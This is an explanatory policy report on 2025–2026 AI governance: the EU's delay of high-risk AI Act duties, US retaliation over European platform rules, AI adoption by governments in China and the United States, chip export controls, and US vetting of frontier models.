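In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former head of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness for the European Commission, the EU's executive. Draghi warned that Europe had largely missed the digital revolution and might miss the AI one too. Only four of the world's top fifty technology companies were European. Close to 30% of the European start-ups that reached a $1 billion valuation between 2008 and 2021 had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. Draghi criticized the number of EU technology laws and the overlap between the AI Act and data protection law. But he did not blame regulation alone, and his most expensive recommendation was an extra €750 billion to €800 billion of investment a year.

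The Commission's AI Continent plan of April 2025 was mostly industrial policy. The Commission promised up to five "gigafactories" (computing centers with about 100,000 advanced chips each) and aimed to triple Europe's data center capacity within five to seven years. Its plans for the AI Act were limited to a help desk for companies and a consultation on where the law caused uncertainty.

Pressure for a delay grew that summer. In June Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, would not rule out postponing parts of the Act if the technical standards were late. On 3 July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman said the next day that there would be no pause. In September Draghi recommended pausing the rules for high-risk systems, and on 18 November the German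 and French governments supported a twelve-month delay. The Commission published its proposal, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the next day.

### What the EU adopted

The European Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). National governments approved it in the Council on 29 June. The law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have applied. The dates below come from an analysis by the law firm Cooley.

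| Duty | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, education and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking, for generators already on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
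| Machine-readable marking, for newer generators | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling people about chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Ban on "nudifier" tools and AI-generated child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

Cooley also lists 2030 as a new deadline for systems that public authorities use, but the 2024 Act already set that deadline for older systems.

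The longest delay therefore affects software that makes or supports decisions about people. Its developers must manage risks, check their training data and allow for human oversight. A job applicant rejected by such software will get these protections sixteen months later than the EU had promised.

The EU delayed the duty to mark AI-generated content by only four months, and only for older systems, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains. The Commission had proposed giving older systems until February 2027, but Parliament and the Council shortened this to 2 December 2026. From that date, the duty covers both old and new systems. Separate duties to disclose deepfakes and AI-written text on matters of public interest began on schedule in August. A publisher need not label such text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

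The delay postpones one AI Act rule that directly affects political information. The Act lists systems designed to influence elections or how people vote as high-risk, and the duties for those systems will not yet apply when France elects a president in April 2027.

The Omnibus also changed some of the Act's requirements. Companies no longer have to "ensure" that their staff understand AI to a sufficient level, medium-sized firms have less paperwork, and most AI in machinery now falls under the EU's machinery law instead. The Omnibus also tightened the Act by banning nudifier tools, as well as general image generators that lack reasonable safeguards against this use. The ban followed a scandal around New Year 2026, when users of xAI's Grok made sexualized pictures of real people.

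### Simplification or retreat

The Commission described its proposal as "targeted simplification measures" that would make the Act's implementation timely and proportionate. A company cannot easily prove that its hiring software meets a legal accuracy requirement if nobody has agreed on how to measure accuracy. Enforcing the requirement anyway would have favored large companies, which can pay lawyers to predict what regulators will want. Parliament emphasized that the Act's main provisions and risk-based approach remain in place.

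In November 2025, before the Commission published its plans, 127 civil society groups and trade unions called them the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. Their criticism also covered a companion proposal on data protection, so only part of it concerns the AI Act. That part fits the Commission's proposal better than the law the EU adopted.

The Commission had wanted to stop requiring developers to register systems they judge exempt from the high-risk rules. Without a public entry, outsiders would have struggled to find out which companies had exempted themselves. Parliament and the Council kept the registration in a simpler form. They also restored a strict limit on using sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias in AI systems. In China in 2023, by contrast, consultation removed safeguards from a strict draft.

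Vera Lúcia Raposo, a law professor who considers the AI Act excessive, has the opposite complaint. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels only gave itself more time. Raposo is right that most high-risk duties survive intact. The delay is still a loss for the people those duties would protect, and it could grow, because companies that won one postponement have a reason to ask for another in 2027.

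### Late standards, lobbying and doubtful governments

The best explanation for the delay that doesn't involve foreign rivals is that the technical standards weren't ready. These standards turn legal requirements into tests and procedures that companies can follow. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to finish them by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Cooley gives this as the primary reason for postponing the stand-alone high-risk rules. Denmark's national standards body, Danish Standards, likewise explains in *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* that lawmakers wanted companies to have the standards before their duties began.

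But the lack of standards does little to explain the Omnibus's weaker duty to train staff or its relief for medium-sized firms. The Commission could also have written "common specifications", which the AI Act allows when standards are late. That would have taken time and expertise, but the Commission had known about the missed deadline for months before it proposed the Omnibus.

European companies probably contributed to the change. They asked for two years and got sixteen months for most high-risk systems. But their influence seems to have been limited, since the Commission rejected their letter in July and agreed to a delay only in November, after Draghi's speech and with Germany and France, the two largest member states, in favor. National governments also had doubts, and Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had called for a pause in June 2025. These doubts mattered because governments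 vote on EU laws in the Council, where a proposal that both Germany and France support is hard to stop.

Both the lobbying and the governments' doubts were partly tied to international competition. The companies argued that the rules endangered Europe's place in the AI race, and German and French leaders presented the delay as part of an effort to depend less on American and Chinese technology. Late standards probably determined which rules the EU postponed and for how long, but fear of falling behind helps explain why so few governments resisted and why the Omnibus changed more than the dates.

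American pressure explains the Omnibus less well. In April 2025 the US mission in Brussels wrote to the Commission to object to its planned code of practice for general-purpose models. The rules for these models are the part of the AI Act that most affects OpenAI and Google. The Commission published the code anyway, and the rules stayed on schedule.

### Washington's case against the Digital Services Act

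The DSA's strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess the risks their services create and take steps to reduce them. They must also keep a public archive of advertisements and give researchers access to data. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Other European and national laws determine which content is illegal.

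In his speech at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President Vance warned against excessive regulation of AI and attacked the DSA's rules on taking down content and policing "so-called misinformation". He said that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. He accepted the need to protect children from predators online, but distinguished this from stopping adults from reading opinions that a government considers false.

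The free speech objection has some basis. The DSA lists negative effects on "civic discourse and electoral processes" among the risks that platforms must reduce, and a company that fears a fine may read that phrase broadly. In August 2024 Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible for the DSA, published a letter warning Musk about his legal duties hours before Musk interviewed Trump live on X. Other Commission officials said they had not approved the letter, but an American could reasonably see it as a European official interfering in a US election. But the DSA does not ban misinformation as such, and it gives users new rights to challenge a platform's decision to remove their posts.

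The Trump administration backed its objections with threats of economic retaliation. In February 2025 a presidential memorandum raised the possibility of tariffs in response to foreign fines and digital taxes. In August Trump threatened further tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries that regulate American technology companies. That December the US trade office warned that it could impose fees or restrictions on European services. According to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*, the office named the software company SAP and the AI company Mistral among the European firms that had enjoyed free access to the American market. The threat to Mistral linked the dispute over platform rules to Europe's ambitions in AI.

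On 23 December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor opinions. One was Breton, who had left office more than a year earlier. The others ran organizations that study or combat online abuse and disinformation: Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon of the German group HateAid. None of the five could make enforcement decisions under the DSA, so barring them put little direct pressure on the Commission. The bans may have had more effect on researchers and campaigners, who supply regulators with evidence and often need to travel to the United States.

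### Enforcement since the fine on X

The visa bans came less than three weeks after the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. Noovo Info's *L’Europe est «prête à défendre» son amende contre X, contestée par Washington* (2026), an AFP article, lists the three violations. X had misled users with blue check marks that supposedly certified an account's identity, had not been transparent enough about advertising, and had not given independent researchers proper access to its data. None of these findings required X to remove a post. The investigation had taken two years, and a more sensitive part, on how X handles illegal content and manipulated information, was still open when the Commission announced the fine.

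X appealed in February 2026 but also changed its practices, and the EU accepted its corrective measures on 15 July, according to Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026). In September the US government asked the EU's court for permission to support X's appeal. It argued that the Commission had overstepped its jurisdiction and had wrongly aimed the penalty at Musk and his other companies as well as X, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US clashes with EU over $136 million fine*. Brett Shumate, the Justice Department official who had backed xAI against Colorado, accused Brussels of trying to "control American engines of innovation and economic growth". The Commission replied that the case did not target any nationality.

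The Commission kept enforcing the DSA after Washington's threats. In January 2026 it opened a new investigation of X over the sexualized pictures made with Grok. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), an article for Ahmed's organization CCDH, describes several other actions. The Commission fined the Chinese shopping platform Temu €200 million for poorly assessing its risks, including the risk that its recommendations promoted illegal products. It also investigated how Snapchat protects children, and provisionally found that Meta had failed to keep children under 13 off Facebook and Instagram.

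The Commission issued more findings in the second half of the year. In July it objected to infinite scrolling, autoplay and other features of Facebook and Instagram that it considers addictive, as MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) reports. In November the European Commission (2026) announced another preliminary finding against TikTok. The latest, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), came on 3 December and accuses Meta of doing too little about scam advertisements, some of which use AI-generated likenesses of public figures to promote fake investments.

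Opponents of the EU's rules also saw no retreat. ITIF (2026), an American think tank that favors retaliation, complained in July that the EU's "general approach to targeting U.S. companies has not changed". Its support for retaliation gives it a reason to say this, but it would also have had a reason to claim credit if the EU had retreated.

The subject of the cases did change. Most of the 2026 actions concern children, fraud, illegal goods or addictive design, and few concern political speech. Children's safety is also the one purpose that Vance had accepted. The Commission may have chosen less provocative cases for that reason, but that explanation is uncertain because it opened its Meta investigation in April 2024, before Trump's return to office, and online safety for children has become a popular cause across Europe. Enforcement under the DSA is also slow. The scam findings against Meta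 took more than two and a half years and are still provisional.

The threats may have influenced timing in a few cases. In September 2025 the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, reportedly delayed a fine on Google under ordinary competition law during trade talks. The Commission imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later.

### The larger fight over the Digital Markets Act

By mid-2026 the trade dispute centered on the Digital Markets Act, which, among other things, bars the largest technology companies from favoring their own services. According to ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, confirmed in April that the two sides were discussing the law "really for the first time ever". In July, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*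 that members of Congress wanted a trade investigation of both this law and the DSA. Such an investigation, under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, can lead to tariffs.

On 23 July the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. Greer said the fine created uncertainty for the EU-US trade deal, according to Euronews' *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says* (2026). Trump announced a Section 301 investigation the next day, writing that the United States was not a "PIGGYBANK" for Europe, as AP reported.

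In October, the United States again warned that it would not lower its tariffs on European steel and other goods unless the EU enforced the Digital Markets Act more gently, according to a Politico article quoted by the digital rights campaigner Jan Penfrat (2026). In November, the US trade office published findings from 14 Section 301 investigations, but it describes them as concerning excess manufacturing capacity, not digital rules (USTR, 2026).

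### Who bears the cost of European rules

The EU delayed AI rules that its own companies disliked but mostly kept the platform rules that Washington disliked. One reason is that the two sets of rules affect different companies. The high-risk AI rules apply to any European bank, hospital or manufacturer that uses AI for certain purposes, so delaying them helps thousands of European businesses. Most of the platforms under the DSA's strictest duties are American or Chinese, so weakening those duties would do little to help European companies.

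This pattern gives some support to the American complaint of discrimination, but the DSA also applies to large European services. The German fashion retailer Zalando went to court to escape the law's strictest duties and lost in 2025. In 2026 the Commission provisionally found against XVideos and XNXX, pornography sites run from the Czech Republic. Chinese-owned Temu received a larger fine than X. The DSA's rules for large platforms will mostly affect foreign companies as long as Europe has few such platforms of its own.

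The EU also has more to lose from weak rules than a country that competes mainly through its companies. The European Commission still says on its *AI Act* page that the law "positions Europe to play a leading role globally". That role depends on foreign companies and governments believing that the EU will enforce its laws. South Korea's AI law, which also regulates high-impact systems, took effect almost two years before the EU's postponed high-risk rules are due to apply. Governments that planned to copy the European rules now have a reason to wait and see whether the EU keeps to its new dates.

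## State support and government adoption of AI in China and the United States

China and the United States also compete over how quickly they adopt AI, including in government offices, hospitals and the armed forces. A government in a hurry to adopt AI has a conflict of interest, because it sets the safety checks and also wants the system running. Rivalry could therefore lead it to adopt AI faster and check it less, though officials have other reasons to hurry, such as a weak economy or a slow bureaucracy.

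### China's AI+ targets

On 21 August 2025, the State Council (2025) turned AI+ from little more than a slogan into a national policy. The policy covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The State Council wants the "penetration rate" of smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

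The State Council did not explain whether these targets count people, companies or devices. Its examples of smart devices include phones, computers, cars and wearables, so people replacing their old phones could bring China much closer to 70% even if offices and factories did not change how they work.

The policy gives local officials a target for AI adoption, but its safety measures have no numbers or dates. The State Council asked for monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response systems to deal with opaque models, false answers and bias. It also wanted to "optimize" the security assessment and filing of AI services, which could mean making them stricter or quicker. It asked for more tolerance of trial and error when organizations try out AI.

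The policy doesn't mention the United States. Its support for Chinese AI chips is consistent with the rivalry between the two countries, but its support for better farm machinery and new services could be explained by a concern for growth alone. The State Council included AI for emotional comfort and companionship among those services, four months before the CAC drafted rules on the harm such products can do.

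### The rush to install DeepSeek

Local governments had started using AI well before the State Council set its targets. *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome, 2025) cites the Chinese think tank Zhiding's count of 72 provincial and city governments that had fully deployed DeepSeek by early March 2025, within two months of R1's release. Guiyang used it for a chatbot, a telephone hotline and emergency dispatch, where it could suggest first aid. Beijing's city government introduced an "AI civil servant" to help people register companies. Shenzhen assured residents that it had tested the model rigorously and that human staff would remain available around the clock.

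In many places, "fully deployed" probably meant less than it suggests. *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*, an issue of political scientist Jeff Ding's ChinAI newsletter, summarizes an investigation by Erica Zhao of the Chinese technology site Leiphone into "all-in-one machines", servers sold with DeepSeek already installed. Many state-owned companies and local governments bought them. The first buyers mainly wanted to boast that they had adopted DeepSeek, and paid little attention to which version of the model would be worth its cost. Vendors often announced that a system was ready and only then began adapting it to the customer's work.

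Demand soon faded. One salesperson told Zhao that inquiries had fallen from hundreds a day to little more than ten since April. Zhao's sources knew of only one vendor with a repeat customer, a research institute that bought two machines. These accounts come from people in the trade, cover only the first half of 2025, and leave out governments that ran DeepSeek in other ways. But they are a better indication of use than the number of announcements.

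Rivalry explains the timing of the rush fairly well, because officials were proud of R1's success against American models. The form of the rush reflects older incentives. The Carnegie Endowment observes that provinces wanted to attract investment and show their competence, and that state companies and local governments rushed to buy AI in the same way after the 2017 national AI plan. Cities also want help with their own paperwork. A Xiamen document translated by CSET lists more than 100 possible uses of AI, with contact details so that companies can offer their products. Most are routine, such as catching errors in forms or helping teachers grade assignments, but several would extend surveillance.

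### What the haste cost

Waste is the best-documented problem so far. According to Thome, Chinese organizations announced more than 500 new data centers in the two years after a national computing plan of February 2022. They had finished at least 150 by the end of 2024, and many stood unused in March 2025. The companies behind these projects include a maker of the flavoring MSG and a textile manufacturer. Most of the construction started before DeepSeek became famous, so it reflects a longer-standing enthusiasm for AI and for government support.

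There is less evidence of harm to the public. In March 2025, Thome found no widespread reports of failures in government services that used DeepSeek, but most of the installations were only weeks old. Local governments that had advertised their success also had little reason to publicize mistakes.

Chinese hospitals used DeepSeek mainly to help doctors with diagnosis and treatment. Of 58 public disclosures by hospitals about their use of it, only 21 clearly mentioned an assessment before deployment. Thirteen gave results, five identified risks and ways to deal with them, and none explained the evaluation in detail. Some hospitals may have tested the model carefully without publishing anything, but other hospitals could not learn from those tests, and patients could not find out how often the model was wrong.

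### Beijing's rules for government chatbots

In October 2025 the central government tried to control the rush. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), issued jointly with the planning ministry, warn officials against "digital formalism", or using technology for show. Under the guidelines, officials should avoid chasing technological leadership for its own sake, building duplicate systems and forcing staff to use unhelpful tools. Counties should in principle share higher-level governments' models rather than build their own.

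The guidelines also describe the checks that agencies should carry out:

- For common tasks such as answering questions from the public, agencies should choose only models that have completed the CAC's filing process.
- Before launch, they should test the model, its answers and its security.
- Services for the public need safeguards against false answers, such as human review or a comparison of several models.
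- Users should see a warning about the model's limits and a label on its output.

Some of the requirements are information controls. Agencies must decide which questions a model should refuse to answer, and find and deal with "sensitive content". When vetting training data, they should also draw on news organizations' experience in reviewing content. Chinese media already screen their own reporting for political problems, so this would let them help shape the answers citizens get from government chatbots.

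The guidelines are, by their own description, a basic reference and set no penalties of their own, although agencies that serve the public must also obey the Interim Measures. They are still good evidence that Beijing thought local governments had been too careless. The central government added detailed checks about seven months after dozens of cities had installed DeepSeek.

### State venture capital

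Chinese governments also invest in AI companies. The Carnegie Endowment reports that the state set up its first venture capital funds in 2005 and that governments created an average of 238 a year between 2013 and 2018. After the 2017 plan, officials directed this system toward AI. Government funds are spread more widely than private investors, who concentrate on the coast, so the state could finance AI companies in inland provinces where private money was scarce.

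State money became more important after R1 because private venture capital was shrinking. State companies and local governments led the new projects despite billions of dollars in debt. In the AI+ policy, the State Council promised more "patient capital", meaning money from investors who can wait years for a return. It also wanted better ways to evaluate and sell state investments in AI and to share their risks, which suggests it knew some would fail.

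*China's AI Policies*, by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, describes a national system in which state-owned companies invest alongside private ones in joint funds. A National AI Industry Investment Fund is one of the state's main instruments. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 binds local governments and gives its major projects priority for central funds. The US federal government, by contrast, influences AI companies mostly as a customer. It committed about $7 billion to cloud computing contracts in the 2022 fiscal year.

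State investment could weaken oversight, because a city may own part of an AI company, buy its products and supervise how its own offices use them. But officials could also use their influence as owners to demand safer products. Rivalry influenced where the state funds invested but did not create them, and most are older than the contest over chatbots.

### American permits, exports and civilian agencies

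Private companies pay for most American AI development, so the federal government has mainly helped by removing obstacles. On 23 July 2025, the day the White House released its AI Action Plan, Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for large data centers, generally those that need more than 100 megawatts of new power. The order directed agencies to use exemptions from environmental review and to offer federal land for construction.

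An environmental review is partly an information rule, because it requires the government to publish a project's likely effects before approving it. If a data center is exempt, its neighbors may learn about those effects later or from the company. An exemption matters less for the many data centers on private land, which mainly need state and local permits that the president cannot waive.

A second order that day created the American AI Exports Program. It required the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, data centers, models and applications, with federal help in financing the packages the department selected. Trump presented this as a way to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. The program is also ordinary export promotion, and American companies would profit from it even if China had no competing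 offer.

The Action Plan attributed limited domestic use of AI more to slow adoption by large organizations than to a shortage of good models. The text in AGORA proposed a "try-first" culture and listed causes of the delay, including distrust of the technology, complicated regulation, and a lack of clear standards for governing AI and reducing its risks. The last cause matters for the race argument, because if hospitals hesitate for lack of an agreed way to test a diagnostic tool, a good safety standard would speed up adoption. The plan accordingly recommended national standards for fields such as healthcare and energy, and studies of how much AI improves productivity at realistic tasks.

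The White House also wanted its own agencies to use more AI, and credited its budget office with removing "onerous" Biden-era rules. The office's April 2025 memo on AI use still required agencies to test "high-impact" systems, such as those that affect people's rights or safety, before using them, and to provide human oversight. An agency's chief AI officer could waive these requirements in particular cases. The administration later added its rules on political neutrality.

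Grok was almost free for every agency, but its low price does not indicate how many employees used it or whether it improved their work.

### The Defense Department's January 2026 memo

The military version of this policy is blunter. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent senior commanders an AI strategy for the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War (2026). He described military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and told the department to treat the risks of moving too slowly as greater than "the risks of imperfect alignment."

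Hegseth did not define "alignment". In AI research, the word means how well a system's behavior matches what people intend, and in that sense he was telling the armed forces to tolerate models that sometimes do the wrong thing. In large organizations, it also commonly means agreement among offices. The sentence appears in a passage about how quickly the department learns and adopts technology, and elsewhere in the memo Hegseth used "aligned" to mean consistent with policy. The AI meaning is more likely because the word appears beside "risks", but the memo is ambiguous.

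On either reading, Hegseth offered no evidence for the comparison and made no exceptions. The memo covers tools that draft office documents as well as AI agents that support battle decisions up to "kill chain execution", the last steps of an attack. A single ranking of the two risks cannot be right for both uses, because a mistake in a travel form is acceptable for the sake of speed, but a mistake in choosing a target could kill civilians or the department's own troops.

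The memo set several deadlines, but its treatment of safety approvals was less direct:

| Step | What the memo changed |
|---|---|
| Refusing the AI office's requests for data | The refusing office must justify itself to a senior official within seven days |
| Installing new commercial models | The goal is within 30 days of public release, and this becomes a main criterion in buying models |
| Authorization to operate, the decision that a system is secure enough to run | Offices should quickly accept one another's authorizations; no deadline |
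| Testing, evaluation and certification | Listed among the areas with "blockers" to eliminate; no deadline |
| Any requirement that is not in a law | A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive it |

Only the approval for sharing data therefore has a strict new time limit. For security and testing, Hegseth gave officials the power to skip requirements and strongly encouraged them to use it. The board's power is broad because many military safeguards are departmental policies. For example, the directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review certain systems before anyone develops or fields them. The board could presumably waive parts of this policy, although Hegseth did not mention the directive.

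The 30-day goal could also shorten testing in practice. Unless the developer gave them early access, evaluators would have one month to check a new model and install it on networks with different levels of secrecy. Hegseth had reason to set the goal, because an old model may be less capable and less reliable than its replacement, but a newer model can fail in ways nobody has discovered.

Hegseth's reporting rules favor speed as well. The main projects must report each month on how quickly they deploy AI, and funding decisions will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects missions. Hegseth asked for no comparable report on errors. Military exercises that don't use AI meaningfully may have their budgets reviewed, so a commander could have a financial reason to include a tool that doesn't help. The Chinese guidelines issued three months earlier warn officials against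 forcing the use of AI in this way.

In a speech quoted by Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth described obstacles in testing and contracting as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". A reasonable argument for this view is that a soldier who lacks a good tool because approval was slow may be in more danger than one who has an imperfect tool. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the official in charge of defense research, thought the department had long used too little AI. Frustration with a slow bureaucracy would justify some of the memo even without a foreign rival.

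The Action Plan had taken a more careful position six months earlier. It acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model gives a particular answer, and that this makes advanced AI hard to use in defense, "where lives are at stake". It recommended research on making models more predictable. It also recommended comparing the level of AI use in the security services of the United States, its competitors and its adversaries, and adjusting American adoption accordingly. This second recommendation tied the pace of adoption directly to a rival's behavior, but the plan treated reliability as something the military needed before it could make full use of AI.

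Hegseth used the race argument even though he believed the United States was ahead, writing that the military must "build on its lead". The Carnegie Endowment has argued that confidence leads to stricter rules in China, but it did not do so in this case. An American official can apparently cite either a lead or a lag to justify the same policy.

In the memo, Hegseth also banned models with ideological "tuning" and told officials to add "any lawful use" terms to AI contracts within 180 days. These terms prevent developers from forbidding lawful uses of their models, although such limits are one of the few checks on military AI from outside the government. The terms help explain the department's later dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons.

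The memo's deadlines are plans, so they don't show how quickly units adopted AI or what went wrong when they did. Outsiders will find both hard to judge because Hegseth described some of the projects only in classified annexes.

### Chip export controls since October 2022

If speed decides the race, the United States has a reason to slow China down as well. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of equipment for making them. The early effects were modest because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, created new ones that stayed within the limits.

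The United States has since both tightened and loosened the controls. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, which would have required licenses for chips worldwide under a tiered system and controlled the weights of some AI models. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

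In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that this followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had become close to Trump. Trump announced that the US government would receive 25% of the revenue from these sales. A month later Hegseth told the armed forces that they must not wait for perfect safeguards.

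On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published license records for chip sales to China. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips, and the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 from Nvidia and its competitor AMD, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, although the department added some of the approved buyers only after they had received their licenses.

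Chip approvals, like adoption announcements, are a poor measure of what happened. None of the approved chips had shipped by May 2026, and Nvidia later halted its H200 shipments to China. The decision is therefore better evidence of the administration's priorities than of China's computing power.

The strategic argument for selling American chips to China is that if Chinese companies depend on them, Chinese chipmakers lose customers and research money, and Washington keeps some influence. But the chips would also help Chinese developers train better models sooner, which export controls were supposed to prevent. Nvidia would profit from the sales whether or not the argument is right, so its support is weak evidence for it.

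Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing them by renting computing power from data centers in other countries, because the export controls covered shipping chips but not using them remotely. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department released a rule to stop this, and it took effect three days later. Exporters now need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo.

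The rule measures computing power in units of "total processing performance", with a threshold of 12 million. An H200 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 of them. The rule adds together the capacity of linked data centers, so operators can't avoid the threshold by dividing work among them. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a license. The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials think companies there might pass them on to China. Many American-owned buyers are exempt from this requirement.

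A scandal made the old arrangement harder to defend. American officials suspected that Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, had helped supply China with restricted chips, and intelligence officials had concluded that one of its former executives was a Chinese intelligence asset. Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November over his relationship with that former executive. He returned 11 days later, after Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the board to take him back.

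The government was also divided over how strict to be. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. A week earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that Commerce was slow to restrict exports to Megaspeed. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. Trump, who left that day for a trip on which he expected to meet Xi Jinping, said he understood both sides. So diplomacy and trade had worked against strict controls, as had Nvidia's profits. Five months earlier, the Commerce Department had hesitated less when it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models.

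Many members of Congress want to give the administration less discretion over chip export controls. In July 2026 they moved to add three bills on chips to the annual defense bill. The Senate proposals would let Congress review licenses for sales to China, ask the Commerce Department to track chips after export, and press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports China's objections.

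On 3 December Tim Scott, the last senior lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, agreed to include the three bills. They would bar sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The administration would still decide case by case on sales of the H200, which is one generation older.

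## The 2026 US debate over slowing and vetting frontier models

Export controls aim to keep American technology from foreign rivals. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied them to two models from the American developer Anthropic, and Americans lost access to both for almost three weeks. Until then the Trump administration had mostly cited competition with China as a reason to leave AI developers alone. It returned to that argument in September, when the heads of several leading companies asked for slower development.

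### The June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company thought it too dangerous to release broadly. Such a model can help a hospital find and fix its weaknesses or help a criminal exploit them. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) says Mythos helped motivate an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June.

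The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who get it next. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, so the public could wait longer than a month. The law firm King & Spalding instead describes the 30 days as running up to public release.

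An earlier draft of the executive order gave the government 90 days for its review. According to the Brennan Center, Trump dropped that draft over concerns that it would stifle innovation. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser until March, reportedly gave up his opposition once the period was cut to 30 days. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* describes the concern as one about American competitiveness. Concern about the AI race therefore probably helped shorten the review period.

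### The letter of 12 June

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a public version of the same model with safeguards against hacking. The ban included foreigners in the United States who were not permanent residents, including some Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

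Commerce used an "is informed" letter, in which officials privately tell one company that it needs a license for a named item. The government usually controls a technology by changing its published export rules, often after asking for comments. Officials had used "is informed" letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. The public could read this one only because Bloomberg published it four days later.

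It is doubtful that answering a foreigner's question counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the arguments, which run roughly as follows:

1. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country.
2. A model's weights are probably technology in this sense, but users never receive them. They send a prompt and get an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers.
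3. In 2016 the Commerce Department explained that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.
4. The government could reply that access lets a rival copy a model's abilities through distillation, and so amounts to acquiring the technology.
5. The rules already cover a similar risk and allow it. Giving a foreigner a program in machine-readable form is not a deemed export, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

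Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. He thinks it plausibly has authority over the weights, and arguably over particular answers that would help someone build a hacking tool, but he finds a ban on all foreign use harder to justify. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover such access.

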